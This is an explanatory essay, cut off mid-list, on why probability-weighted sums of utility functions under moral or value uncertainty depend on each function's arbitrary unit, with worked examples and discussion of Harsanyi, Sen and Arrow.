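# Why probability-weighted sums of utility functions depend on each function's scale

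## What a utility function is, and which of its numbers carry meaning

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. A gamble's expected number is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, moral philosophers use them to represent how good each outcome is according to a moral theory, and AI researchers use them to specify a machine's goal.

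Sometimes nobody knows which utility function is right. For example, a person may hesitate between two moral theories, or a machine may have to infer what its users want. A common recommendation is to multiply each candidate function by the probability that it is right, add the products, and choose the option with the highest total. But multiplying every value of a utility function by ten produces a function that describes exactly the same preferences and contributes ten times as much to the total. Nothing in the standard theory determines which version belongs in the sum, and the way the numbers are constructed explains why.

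### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

Early in the twentieth century, many economists doubted that numerical utilities made sense. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts the argument of Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" that people's choices are the only secure evidence about utility, and that choices reveal only an order. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three drinks fit those choices no better than 100, 0 and −8. If utilities represented nothing more than this order, the advice to maximize expected utility would be indefensible, because the winning act would often depend on an arbitrary choice between such lists of numbers.

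The solution was to look at choices between gambles. Frank Ramsey saw this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, adding a full proof to the second edition in 1947. The definitions here follow Bonanno (2015), an open-access textbook on game theory. An outcome is any way things could turn out that matters to the agent, such as a sum of money, a state of health, or rain on the day of a garden party. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities sum to 1. A sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The agent's preferences are its ranking of all the lotteries, with ties allowed.

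Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what such a ranking has to look like before expected utilities can represent it. In the compact modern form that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give, there are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if a first lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
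- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order as it was.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of the outer two is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected values rank all the lotteries as the agent does. The theorem's uniqueness clause says that this function is unique only up to positive affine transformation, which means multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. Some textbooks divide the axioms into four and others into five, but the uniqueness clause is the same in all of them.

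Some rankings of lotteries cannot be represented by a utility function. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put some choices to people with good training in probability. Most of them preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. Most also preferred $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Bonanno shows that if the utility of nothing is 0 and that of $5 million is 1, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be below 89/90 and the second requires it to be above 89/90, so no utility function fits both. Bonanno takes this as a reason to read expected utility theory as an account of how rational people should choose, since it fails to describe how people do choose.

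Continuity is the axiom that allows a single number to represent each outcome. An agent violates it if it regards some disaster as so bad that no gain elsewhere is worth any chance of it, however small. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved for this case in 1954. Without continuity, each outcome may need a list of numbers, and the agent compares the lists entry by entry, the way a dictionary orders words. Adding up one number per hypothesis therefore assumes that every hypothesis satisfies continuity.

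### How the numbers are built

Suppose an agent ranks four drinks, from best to worst, as tea, coffee, water and milk. We assign tea a utility of 1 and milk a utility of 0. To find coffee's utility, we ask the agent for the probability *p* at which a gamble that yields tea with probability *p*, and milk otherwise, is exactly as good as coffee for certain. Continuity guarantees that such a *p* exists. Suppose the answer is 0.4, the figure in one of Bonanno's worked examples. The gamble has expected utility 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so coffee must also have utility 0.4. If the agent's answer for water is 0.2, water has utility 0.2.

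The two anchors need not be the worst and best outcomes. If champagne is added later, and the agent finds tea (utility 1) exactly as good as an even chance of champagne or milk (utility 0), then champagne has utility 2, since half of 2 is 1.

These numbers also rank every other lottery correctly, which Bonanno proves by substitution. Suppose the agent faces an even chance of coffee or water. It regards coffee as equal to a 40% chance of tea (with milk otherwise) and water as equal to a 20% chance of tea, so by independence it is indifferent to swapping each drink for its equivalent gamble. The result is a gamble between tea and milk with a 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 30% chance of tea. Any lottery over the four drinks reduces in this way to a gamble between tea and milk, and the chance of tea is the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of tea, it prefers the lottery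 with the higher expected utility.

The values 0 and 1 for milk and tea were free choices. One of them fixed the function's zero point, the outcome level that has the value 0. Adding a constant to the function moves the zero point. The two choices together fixed its unit, the size given to one step of the function, and multiplying the function by a positive number changes the unit. Here are the original function *u* and a second version, 10*u* − 2, with a different unit and a different zero point:

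| | Milk | Water | Coffee | Tea | Even chance of tea or milk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *u* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10*u* − 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Both rows put the gamble in the last column between coffee and tea, and the agreement holds for every lottery. If a lottery yields outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its expected value under *au* + *b* is

*p*₁(*au*(*o*₁) + *b*) + … + *p*ₙ(*au*(*o*ₙ) + *b*) = *a* × (expected value under *u*) + *b*,

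because the probabilities sum to 1 and the *b*'s therefore add up to exactly one *b*. Multiplying two numbers by the same positive *a* and adding the same *b* never reverses their order. (A negative *a* would reverse it, hence the word "positive" in the theorem.)

The other half of the uniqueness clause is that no further versions exist. Suppose two functions both represent the agent's preferences, and rescale each so that milk is 0 and tea is 1. They must then agree about coffee. If one gave coffee 0.4 and the other 0.3, the agent would be indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 40% chance of tea and a 60% chance of milk according to the first function, but would prefer the gamble according to the second. Only one of these can be true, so one of the functions would not represent the agent's preferences. Once the zero point and the unit are fixed, the agent's choices determine every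 other value.

### What survives a change of unit and zero point

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that temperature works the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which is a positive affine transformation. The second temperature is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, because the ratio depends on where each scale has its zero.

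Ratios between differences, however, are the same on both scales. A third temperature, 40 degrees Celsius, is 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18 degrees, again two to one. Scales like these, whose unit and zero are both conventional, are called interval scales. Length has a natural zero, so only its unit is conventional. A pencil may measure 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches, but an arm four times as long in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

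In the table of drinks, the step from milk to coffee divided by the step from milk to tea is 0.4/1 in the first row and 4/10 in the second. The ratio is the same because it is the probability that the agent named when it compared coffee with the gamble, so it carries information about the agent's choices. The value of coffee by itself, 0.4 or 2, carries no such information. Neither does the claim that coffee is twice as good as water. That claim is true of the numbers in the first row but makes no sense in the second, where water has the value 0.

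Differences within one utility function can therefore be compared with each other, but the theorem provides no way to compare differences across two separate functions. Similarly, if one thermometer has risen by 18 degrees and another by 10, nobody can tell which room has warmed more without knowing the scales. Dipping both thermometers in freezing water and then in boiling water would give the conversion. The values of milk and tea give the conversion between the two rows of the table in the same way, because both rows describe one agent's preferences. This method fails for two agents with different preferences. Suppose Ann's step from milk to coffee is 0.4 on her function and Bob's is 3 on his. Dividing Bob's function by 100 would make his step smaller than Ann's without changing any of his choices. Their choices among drinks, even taken together, therefore can't show whose step is larger.

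### Several candidate functions for one agent

All of this concerns an agent whose preferences are settled. London and Mohseni (2025) write in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the most compelling arguments for maximizing expected utility apply to an agent with stable values, which one utility function can represent up to positive affine transformation. People, machines and institutions are often unsure about their own values, and London and Mohseni treat this uncertainty as separate from uncertainty about the state of the world.

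To describe such an agent one needs a few more terms. A value hypothesis is one candidate utility function together with the claim that it is the right one to act on. A value learner is an agent that holds probabilities over utility functions and updates them on evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, models value learning in this way, as one of several options, and LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes an earlier proposal by Daniel Dewey for an agent with a pool of possible utility functions. The weighted sum is the sum, over all value hypotheses, of probability times utility. For hypotheses *H*₁ to *H*ₖ with utility functions *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, the weighted sum for an outcome *o* is

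*P*(*H*₁)*u*₁(*o*) + … + *P*(*H*ₖ)*u*ₖ(*o*).

Suppose an assistant has to order a drink for a guest whose tastes it does not know. It gives probability 0.7 to the tastes in the table's first row and 0.3 to tastes with utilities of 1 for milk, 0.5 for water, 0.3 for coffee and 0 for tea. The weighted sum for tea is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Coffee gets 0.37, milk 0.30 and water 0.29, so the assistant orders tea.

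A probability-weighted sum of utility functions looks like an expected utility calculation, which multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the results. The kind of probability involved raises no obvious objection either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had objective chances in mind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism doesn't require any one interpretation, and that many theorists read the probabilities as degrees of belief. A degree of belief in a value hypothesis might seem to be another such probability.

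The theorem derives one utility function from one preference ordering. An ordinary expected utility uses that same function, *u*, in every term, so replacing *u* with *au* + *b* multiplies the whole total by *a* and adds *b*, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. In the weighted sum, *u*₁ and *u*₂ represent two different orderings, and the uniqueness clause applies to each separately. Each function has its own *a*, which can be changed without changing the other's, so there is no common factor to take outside the sum. The assistant put the best drink at 1 and the worst at 0 under both hypotheses, but the theorem equally allows the best drink to be at 1 under one hypothesis and at 10 under the other, and that choice can change the order of the drinks.

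The theorem could cover the sum if the agent had a further preference ordering, over lotteries with prizes such as "tea, in a case where the first hypothesis is right" and "milk, in a case where the second is right". If that ordering satisfied the four axioms, it would have a single utility function, and the two hypotheses would share a unit. But neither hypothesis contains such an ordering. Each ranks drinks only on the supposition that it is correct. That ranking doesn't determine how much a good drink under one hypothesis is worth compared with a good drink under the other, so anyone who adds the two functions has made that comparison, knowingly or not.

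An agent can also do without a common unit. London and Mohseni describe a procedure that the philosopher Isaac Levi set out in 1990 for an agent that cannot yet reconcile its values. The agent considers every possible weighting of them and, roughly, keeps each option that comes out best under at least one. Rescaling one of the functions only changes which weighting gives which ranking, and the procedure considers every weighting anyway. For the guest, it rules out coffee and water and keeps both tea and milk. It would keep both whatever the probabilities were, so the assistant's 70% confidence in the tea-drinking hypothesis does not affect the result. For the probabilities to count, the assistant needs a unit for each function.

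## How a candidate's unit multiplies its probability

Suppose an agent has *n* value hypotheses with utility functions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and ranks its options by the weighted sum. Philosophers who apply this rule to moral theories call it maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where the choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. By the uniqueness clause, anyone may replace each *u*ᵢ with *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, for any positive *a*ᵢ and any *b*ᵢ. The weighted sum for an option *o* then becomes

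(*p*₁*a*₁*u*₁(*o*) + … + *p*ₙ*a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*o*)) + (*p*₁*b*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*b*ₙ).

The second bracket does not contain *o*, so it adds the same amount to every option and does not affect the comparison. An agent therefore only has to compare differences in value across hypotheses, never absolute levels, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They assume that the agent's probabilities for the hypotheses do not depend on which option it takes. Without that assumption, the constants may not cancel.

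The multipliers in the first bracket do not cancel. In the sum, hypothesis *i*'s utility function is multiplied by *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, the product of its probability and its unit, and this product is its effective weight. Doubling a hypothesis's unit changes the agent's choices exactly as doubling its odds against all the others would.

Multiplying every *a*ᵢ by the same positive number multiplies all the totals by that number without changing their order, so only the ratios between the units matter. We can therefore set *a*₁ to 1, which leaves *n* − 1 free numbers. Two hypotheses need one exchange rate, and ten need nine. The remaining rates follow from these. For example, if one unit of the second hypothesis counts as 4 units of the first, and one unit of the third counts as 5 of the second, then one unit of the third counts as 20 of the first.

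The philosopher Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens averaging across theories to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. The numbers average to 11.5. Write the length as 22.86 centimetres and they average to 18.43, although neither the length nor the temperature has changed. Carr's example of such a pair is a theory on which only happiness has value and a theory on which only virtue does. The happiness theory gives no rate at which virtue trades against happiness, because it gives virtue no value at all, and the virtue theory is just as silent about happiness. Carr nonetheless calls this the "easy" problem of comparing theories and thinks that there is reason for optimism about solving it. (The "hard" problem concerns theories that only put options in order and have no meaningful differences to compare.)

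### Three options and one free number

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to hypothesis H1 and 0.1 to hypothesis H2, and has to choose between options A, B and C. H1 gives the options the values 1, 0.8 and 0. H2 gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, multiplied by a unit *k*.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 (probability 0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| H2 (probability 0.1) | 0 | 0.5*k* | *k* |
| Weighted sum | 0.9 | 0.72 + 0.05*k* | 0.1*k* |

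At *k* = 1 the sums for A, B and C are 0.9, 0.77 and 0.1, and the agent chooses A. At *k* = 5 they are 0.9, 0.97 and 0.5, and it chooses B. At *k* = 20 they are 0.9, 1.72 and 2, and it chooses C. A and B tie when 0.9 = 0.72 + 0.05*k*, at *k* = 3.6. B and C tie when 0.72 + 0.05*k* = 0.1*k*, at *k* = 14.4. So the agent chooses A when *k* is below 3.6, B when it is between 3.6 and 14.4, and C when it is above 14.4.

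Changing *k* does not change the preferences under either hypothesis. Under H2, C is better than B and B is better than A at every *k*, and B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. The probabilities also stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Yet the agent's choice moves from the best option under H1 to the worst.

The switching points have a simple structure. Moving from A to B costs 0.2 under H1 and gains 0.5*k* under H2. The move is worth making once 0.1 × 0.5*k* exceeds 0.9 × 0.2, that is, once

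*k* > (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.5) = 9 × 0.4 = 3.6.

The 9 is the odds in favour of H1. The 0.4 is a difference in H1's utility divided by a difference in H2's, before H2's is multiplied by the unit *k*. For the move from B to C, the loss under H1 is 0.8 and the gain under H2 is again 0.5*k*, so the threshold is 9 × (0.8 / 0.5) = 14.4.

Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a hypothesis's weight sets the ratio at which the agent makes trade-offs, and does not set aside a share of the resources for it. H2's probability of 0.1 therefore doesn't guarantee it a tenth of the agent's resources, and at *k* = 1 the agent chooses A, the worst option under H2. In an example from the discussion under the post, a machine is 50% confident in a function that counts paperclips and 50% confident in one that counts staples. If each function is scaled so that a universe full of the object it counts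 has the value 1, a universe of nothing but paperclips gets 0.5 in the weighted sum. The machine could also fill the universe with hybrids that serve as both paperclip and staple, but if they are so bulky that such a universe has a value of only 0.4 on each function, it gets 0.4 in the sum. Changing either function's unit would not make the machine choose the hybrids, since it would only increase the advantage of paperclips or staples.

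Demski also estimates that the true utility function needs a weight above one half before the agent is guaranteed to give it any consideration. Below that, an outcome that is as bad as possible on the true function could still win by scoring well enough on all the others. This threshold also depends on the functions' units. It is one half if every function runs from 0 to 1, but if the rivals run from 0 to 9 while the true function still runs from 0 to 1, the true function needs a probability above 0.9.

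### What evidence can offset

A value learner might seem to be able to study its way out of the difficulty. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is right divided by its probability if the second is right. The ratio of the two effective weights after the evidence comes in is therefore

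(*p*₁/*p*₂) × (likelihood ratio) × (*a*₁/*a*₂).

Evidence and units enter as factors of the same product, so one can make up for the other exactly. Start from *k* = 1 in the example and suppose that the agent observes something 3.6 times as likely under H2 as under H1. The odds in favour of H1 fall from 9 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, and A and B tie, just as they did when the evidence stayed the same and *k* rose to 3.6. (For the same reason, it's not obvious that anyone could work out the agent's probabilities and its units separately by watching what it chooses.)

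Now suppose that *k* is 10, so the agent chooses B. If someone rewrites H2 with a unit 1,000 times larger, the agent switches to C. Restoring B's original lead over C takes evidence that favours H1 by 1,000 to 1. That evidence raises the odds on H1 to 9,000 to 1, so the agent is about 99.99% sure of H1, but it still chooses B over A, the best option under H1.

Ten observations can be enough to offset a factor of 1,000. If they are independent and each is twice as likely under H1 as under H2, together they favour H1 by 1,024 to 1. If the evidence keeps favouring H1, it will eventually outweigh any fixed unit. But the observations change only *p*₁ and *p*₂. They provide no information about how large H2's unit should have been, so how long H2 influences the agent's choices still depends on a number the agent hasn't learned.

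Moral theories can produce much larger factors than 1,000. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong considers an agent that is almost certain of average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, and gives a little credence to total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, the agent can create one person with high welfare or a thousand people with lower welfare. If these welfare levels are 10 and 1 and the credence in total utilitarianism is 1%, the world with one person gets 10 in the weighted sum, since both theories assign it 10. The world with a thousand people gets 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the agent creates the thousand people even though it is 99% sure that this is the worse choice.

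Armstrong then adds an "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population, and an option to create ten thousand people. Even if each person's welfare is only 0.1, the value of that world under this theory has about 3,000 digits. A one-in-a-trillion probability that the theory is right is far more than enough to determine the agent's choice. Cancelling a factor of that size would take about ten thousand observations, each favouring the rival theories by two to one, plus another observation for every additional person the agent could create.

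MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deny that it makes sense to say more is at stake under one theory, such as exponential utilitarianism, than under another when there is no fact about how the two compare. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) shows that average and total utilitarianism can each be made to dominate the other. Suppose that the two theories attach the same importance to a difference in welfare in a world with only one inhabitant. In a world of 8 billion people, one more unit of welfare for one person raises the total by 1 and the average by one 8-billionth, so total utilitarianism settles almost every practical question about population. Suppose instead that the theories attach the same importance to that unit in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. This multiplies the average utilitarian's function by 10¹⁰⁰. In the world of 8 billion, the unit now counts for roughly 10⁹⁰ times as much under average utilitarianism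 as under total utilitarianism, so average utilitarianism settles almost everything. The agent's credences and each theory's ranking of worlds are the same in both cases.

### When the unit makes no difference

The agent can choose without settling the unit if one option is at least as good as every other under every hypothesis. Each term in that option's sum is then at least as large as the same hypothesis's term for any other option, and multiplying both terms by the same positive number doesn't change that. If the example also included an option D with the value 1 under H1 and *k* under H2, its sum would be 0.9 + 0.1*k*, which is higher than the sums for A, B and C for every positive *k*. The hypotheses can still disagree about all the other options.

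A hypothesis that ranks all the available options as equal never affects the choice either. It adds the same amount to each option's total, so its unit does not matter, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord remark. If an agent is uncertain between two theories and one of them ranks the options as equal, the choice depends only on the other.

These cases cover every possibility as long as *k* can be any positive number. The sum depends almost entirely on H1's utility function when *k* is close to zero and on H2's when *k* is very large, so an option that wins for every *k* must be best, or tied for best, under both hypotheses. If no option meets that condition, the winner changes as *k* grows.

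The agent can still rule out some options. An option E with values 0.7 under H1 and 0.4*k* under H2 is worse than B under both, so it loses to B at every *k*. Partial agreement about the unit can also help. If everyone involved accepts that *k* lies between 4 and 14, they can choose B without settling the exact value of *k*, even though B is not the best option under either hypothesis.

If the plausible values of *k* lie on both sides of a switching point, the option that wins when the agent averages over them can depend on whether it holds H1's or H2's unit fixed. Suppose the agent thinks that *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 19. With H1's unit fixed, the average *k* is 10, at which B wins. With H2's unit fixed, H1's unit is equally likely to be 1 or 1/19, which averages to about 0.53. This is equivalent to a *k* of 1.9, at which A wins. Both calculations start from the same uncertainty,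 so the agent has to choose a common scale before it can take the average.

### Leaving the functions as written

Whoever writes down the values of a hypothesis's utility function also picks its unit. An agent that adds these functions as they stand is therefore using the units already picked.

Fixing the unit by convention does no harm with one function at a time. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare pairs of outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts, and infer how much weight each person gives to objectives such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. The unit of each person's weights is arbitrary, so the researchers fix it by convention. They use two conventions because some of their algorithms work with weights that add up to 1, and others with weights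 whose squares add up to 1.

Both conventions describe each person equally well, but they would give different results in a sum over people. For example, if there are four objectives, a person who cares about only one has weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 under either convention. A person who cares about all four equally has weights of 1/4 each under the first convention and 1/2 each under the second. Switching from the first convention to the second would therefore double the influence of the person who cares about all four, relative to the other person, even though neither person's preferences changed.

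The scale of utilities is also arbitrary when researchers fit them to noisy choices. In a common statistical model, a person picks better options more often, and a sensitivity parameter controls how much more often. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that multiplying all the utilities by a number and dividing the sensitivity by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 fixes the scale, which gives the sensitivity a definite meaning. For a single decision-maker this only chooses the units, but when an agent adds two value hypotheses together, it also makes the substantive assumption that the difference between the worst and best outcomes counts equally under both.

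Adding the functions as written also fixes an exchange rate, since it sets *k* to 1 for whatever notation each function uses. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject taking the numbers at face value, using an example with two equally likely theories and three options. The first theory values the options at 10, 9 and 0, and the second at 0, 90 and 100. The probability-weighted sums are 5, 49.5 and 50, so the third option wins narrowly. Writing the second theory's values as 0, 9 and 10 instead changes the sums to 5, 9 and 5, and the middle option wins easily.

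Researchers have run into this when building artificial agents. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) call the weighted sum "scale-sensitive" and warn that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get undue weight against one measured in "utils". They demonstrate the effect with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit *X* people unless the agent switches it to a track where it will hit one. Their utilitarian function is minus the number of people harmed. Their deontological function, which represents rule-based morality, gives −1 to switching and 0 to doing nothing. A second version of the deontological function replaces −1 with −10. Both versions express the same preferences, and Ecoffet and Lehman see no fact of the matter about which is more correct, because nobody knows how to compare a count of people harmed with a measure of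 how far the agent caused the harm. The choice of version still strongly affected what the agent did.

Suppose the agent's credence in deontology is 0.4. If deontology assigns −1 to switching, then switching gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = −1 and doing nothing gets −0.6*X*, so the agent switches whenever *X* is at least 2. If deontology assigns −10 instead, switching gets −4.6, and the agent switches only when *X* is at least 8. With five people on the track, the agent therefore switches and saves four lives on balance if the rule against causing harm is written with −1, but does nothing if it is written with −10.

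The practice continues. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a robot that must decide between two rooms. Utilitarianism gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, while deontology gives the left room 0 and the right room 3. For the left room the robot's credence in utilitarianism is 0.2, and for the right room its credence in deontology is 0.4, so the sums are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the robot chooses the right room. Had the deontological value been 0.4 instead of 3, the right room would have got 0.16 and the robot would have gone left. Deontology would still have preferred the right room. (Since the credences differ between the rooms, adding a constant to the deontological values could change the robot's choice too.)

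Someone who writes 1 for the utilitarian's gain and 3 for the deontologist's may intend the numbers to be comparable, so that the deontologist's gain is three times as important. In that case *k* = 1 is right for this notation, and the weighted sum gives the intended result. But that person is making an intertheoretic comparison, and needs a reason for it that neither function provides.

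## The same problem in welfare economics, 1932 to 1977

Economists argued about this kind of sum long before philosophers applied it to moral theories. In their version, each utility function belongs to a different person, and the sum ranks policies for society. Some economists had defended taxing the rich to help the poor by arguing that an extra pound brings more satisfaction to a poor person than to a rich one. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics replied that nobody can scientifically compare different people's satisfaction. We can watch Ann choose tea over coffee, but no observation could show that tea gives her more satisfaction than it gives Bob.

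In 1938 Robbins retold a story about an official in India who explains to a Brahmin the utilitarian rule that everyone counts equally. The Brahmin answers that he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he knew of no evidence that could refute a ten-to-one exchange rate between their satisfactions or establish a one-to-one rate. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, reports that Robbins considered such comparisons "purely normative" and still gave normative analysis an important role in economics. On that view, a government may add up satisfactions if it admits that the exchange rates are its own value judgements.

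### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities from premises that contain no comparison between people:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too. ("Society" can be a government, or an impartial observer who ranks policies on everyone's behalf.)
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one lottery to another, so does society, and if everyone is indifferent, so is society. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

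Harsanyi concluded that society's utility function *W* must be a weighted sum of the individual functions, plus a constant:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*.

The proof begins with two lotteries that give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too, and *W* has the same value for both. *W* therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. Now suppose a fair coin decides between any two lotteries. Each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is society's, because individuals and society both obey the axioms. The same holds for any other mixing proportions. *W* must therefore preserve averages, and the only functions of the list that do so are weighted sums plus a constant. This argument uses only the indifference part of the Pareto principle, as Brandl and Brandt (2017) also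 note in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. The preference part lets us choose weights that aren't negative.

Suppose society's function is *u*(Ann) + *u*(Bob), with weights of 1 and 1. If we multiply Bob's function by 100, we must divide his weight by 100 to describe the same social preferences, so the weights become 1 and 0.01. In general, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ equals (*w*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ) × (*a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ), so multiplying a function by *a*ᵢ divides its weight by *a*ᵢ. The weights alone therefore don't show whether society treats Ann and Bob equally or neglects one of them. In the previous section's example, the multipliers were probabilities, which stayed fixed, so a change of unit changed the agent's choice. Harsanyi's theorem instead takes society's ranking as given, so the weights change to offset any change of unit.

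Harsanyi proved that the weights exist but "does not identify the weights", as Peitler and Schlag (2024) write in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. We could calculate them if we already knew how society resolves conflicts. For example, we can set Ann's and Bob's utilities to 0 for their worst outcomes and 1 for their best. If society thinks that raising Ann's chance of her best outcome by 10 percentage points exactly makes up for lowering Bob's by 20, then 0.1*w*(Ann) = 0.2*w*(Bob), and Ann's weight is twice Bob's. But someone who needs the sum to resolve such conflicts can't get the weights this way.

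The theorem also applies to value hypotheses if we replace people with hypotheses and society's ranking with the agent's overall ranking. If that overall ranking obeys the axioms and respects unanimity among the hypotheses, the agent maximizes some weighted sum of their utility functions. The hypotheses' probabilities don't appear in the premises, though, so the theorem doesn't separate a weight into a probability and a unit.

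Another limit, which Brandl and Brandt point out, is that Harsanyi considered one collection of individual preferences at a time, so the weights may depend on those preferences. If Bob develops a taste for opera, the theorem allows society to cut his weight to a hundredth of what it was. Preventing this takes further axioms that link the social rankings for different collections of preferences.

### Sen's objection

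Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximize total welfare. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen objected that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function represents a person's preferences among gambles and need not measure that person's welfare.

Suppose we could measure welfare independently, and that Ann and Bob are both cautious about it, so that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Each is then indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. One policy gives them 9 each, and another gives Ann 25 and Bob 0. A utilitarian chooses the second policy because total welfare is higher, 25 against 18. A society that adds their utility functions with equal weights chooses the first because the sum of the square roots is higher, 6 against 5, so it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises without being utilitarian.

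Harsanyi replied that the risks people would run for an outcome show how important it is to them, and that a utilitarian should add up this importance. The philosopher John Broome later suggested that talk of amounts of good may get its meaning partly from how we weigh gains and losses under risk. The dispute depends on whether welfare has a scale independent of such weighing. If Broome is right, it may not, and then there would be no basis for saying that the step from 25 to 100 is three times the step from 0 to 25, or for taking the square root of these numbers.

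Neither answer supplies a common unit. Even if Harsanyi was right, we still need an exchange rate between Ann's function and Bob's. If Sen was right, a moral theory that counts lives saved might also be cautious about risking them, and its utility function would reflect that caution. The sum could then misrepresent how much value the theory attaches to each outcome, whatever unit the agent chose for it.

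### One agent with several values

Harsanyi assumed that society already has a utility function. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 LessWrong post that restates a result of Armstrong's, drops this assumption. It concerns one person with several values, such as their own welfare, their family's and everyone's, each measured by a function. The person chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do in every possible situation. They can also mix policies by drawing lots, so for any two policies and any proportions, some policy gives the corresponding average on every value. If no other policy does at least as well as the chosen one on every value and better on at least one, the chosen policy maximizes a weighted sum of the values, with nonnegative weights.

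Without such weights, an agent's choices can leave both it and strangers with less welfare than they could have had. For example, on Monday an agent can gain 2 units of welfare for itself or 1 unit for strangers, and it chooses the strangers. On Tuesday it can gain 1 unit for itself or 1.5 units for strangers, and it chooses itself. Neither choice is a mistake on its own, because each trades one thing the agent values for another. But over the two days the agent gains 1 unit for itself and 1 for strangers, when the opposite choices would have gained 2 for itself and 1.5 for strangers.

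The agent's two choices implied inconsistent exchange rates between its own welfare and strangers' welfare. If one unit of strangers' welfare is worth *r* units of its own, Monday's choice requires *r* to be at least 2, and Tuesday's requires *r* to be at most 2/3. The agent can avoid the loss with any fixed *r*, but the outcome depends on which *r* it has. Below 2/3, it gets 3 units for itself and none for strangers. Between 2/3 and 2, it gets 2 for itself and 1.5 for strangers. Above 2, it gets none for itself and 2.5 for strangers. None of these outcomes is better than another for both the agent and strangers. The theorem gives the agent a reason to have a fixed exchange rate but doesn't determine what that rate should be.

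In the comments on the post, Wei Dai argued that an agent can avoid every unanimously worse option without using one fixed set of weights. Reproducing its choices might require different weights for different sets of options. The post's defence is that the agent should assess the whole policy in advance, as in the two-day example. But then which policies are unanimously worse depends on how likely the agent thinks each situation is, and the post concedes that it is unclear whether the agent should use its present or earlier beliefs.

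### Why rescaling leaves only the direction of each preference

One can also look for a rule that takes any list of individual preferences and returns a social ranking. Kenneth Arrow had studied such rules in 1951, using only the order in which each person ranks the options. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out Arrow's four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
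- Pareto: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society does too.
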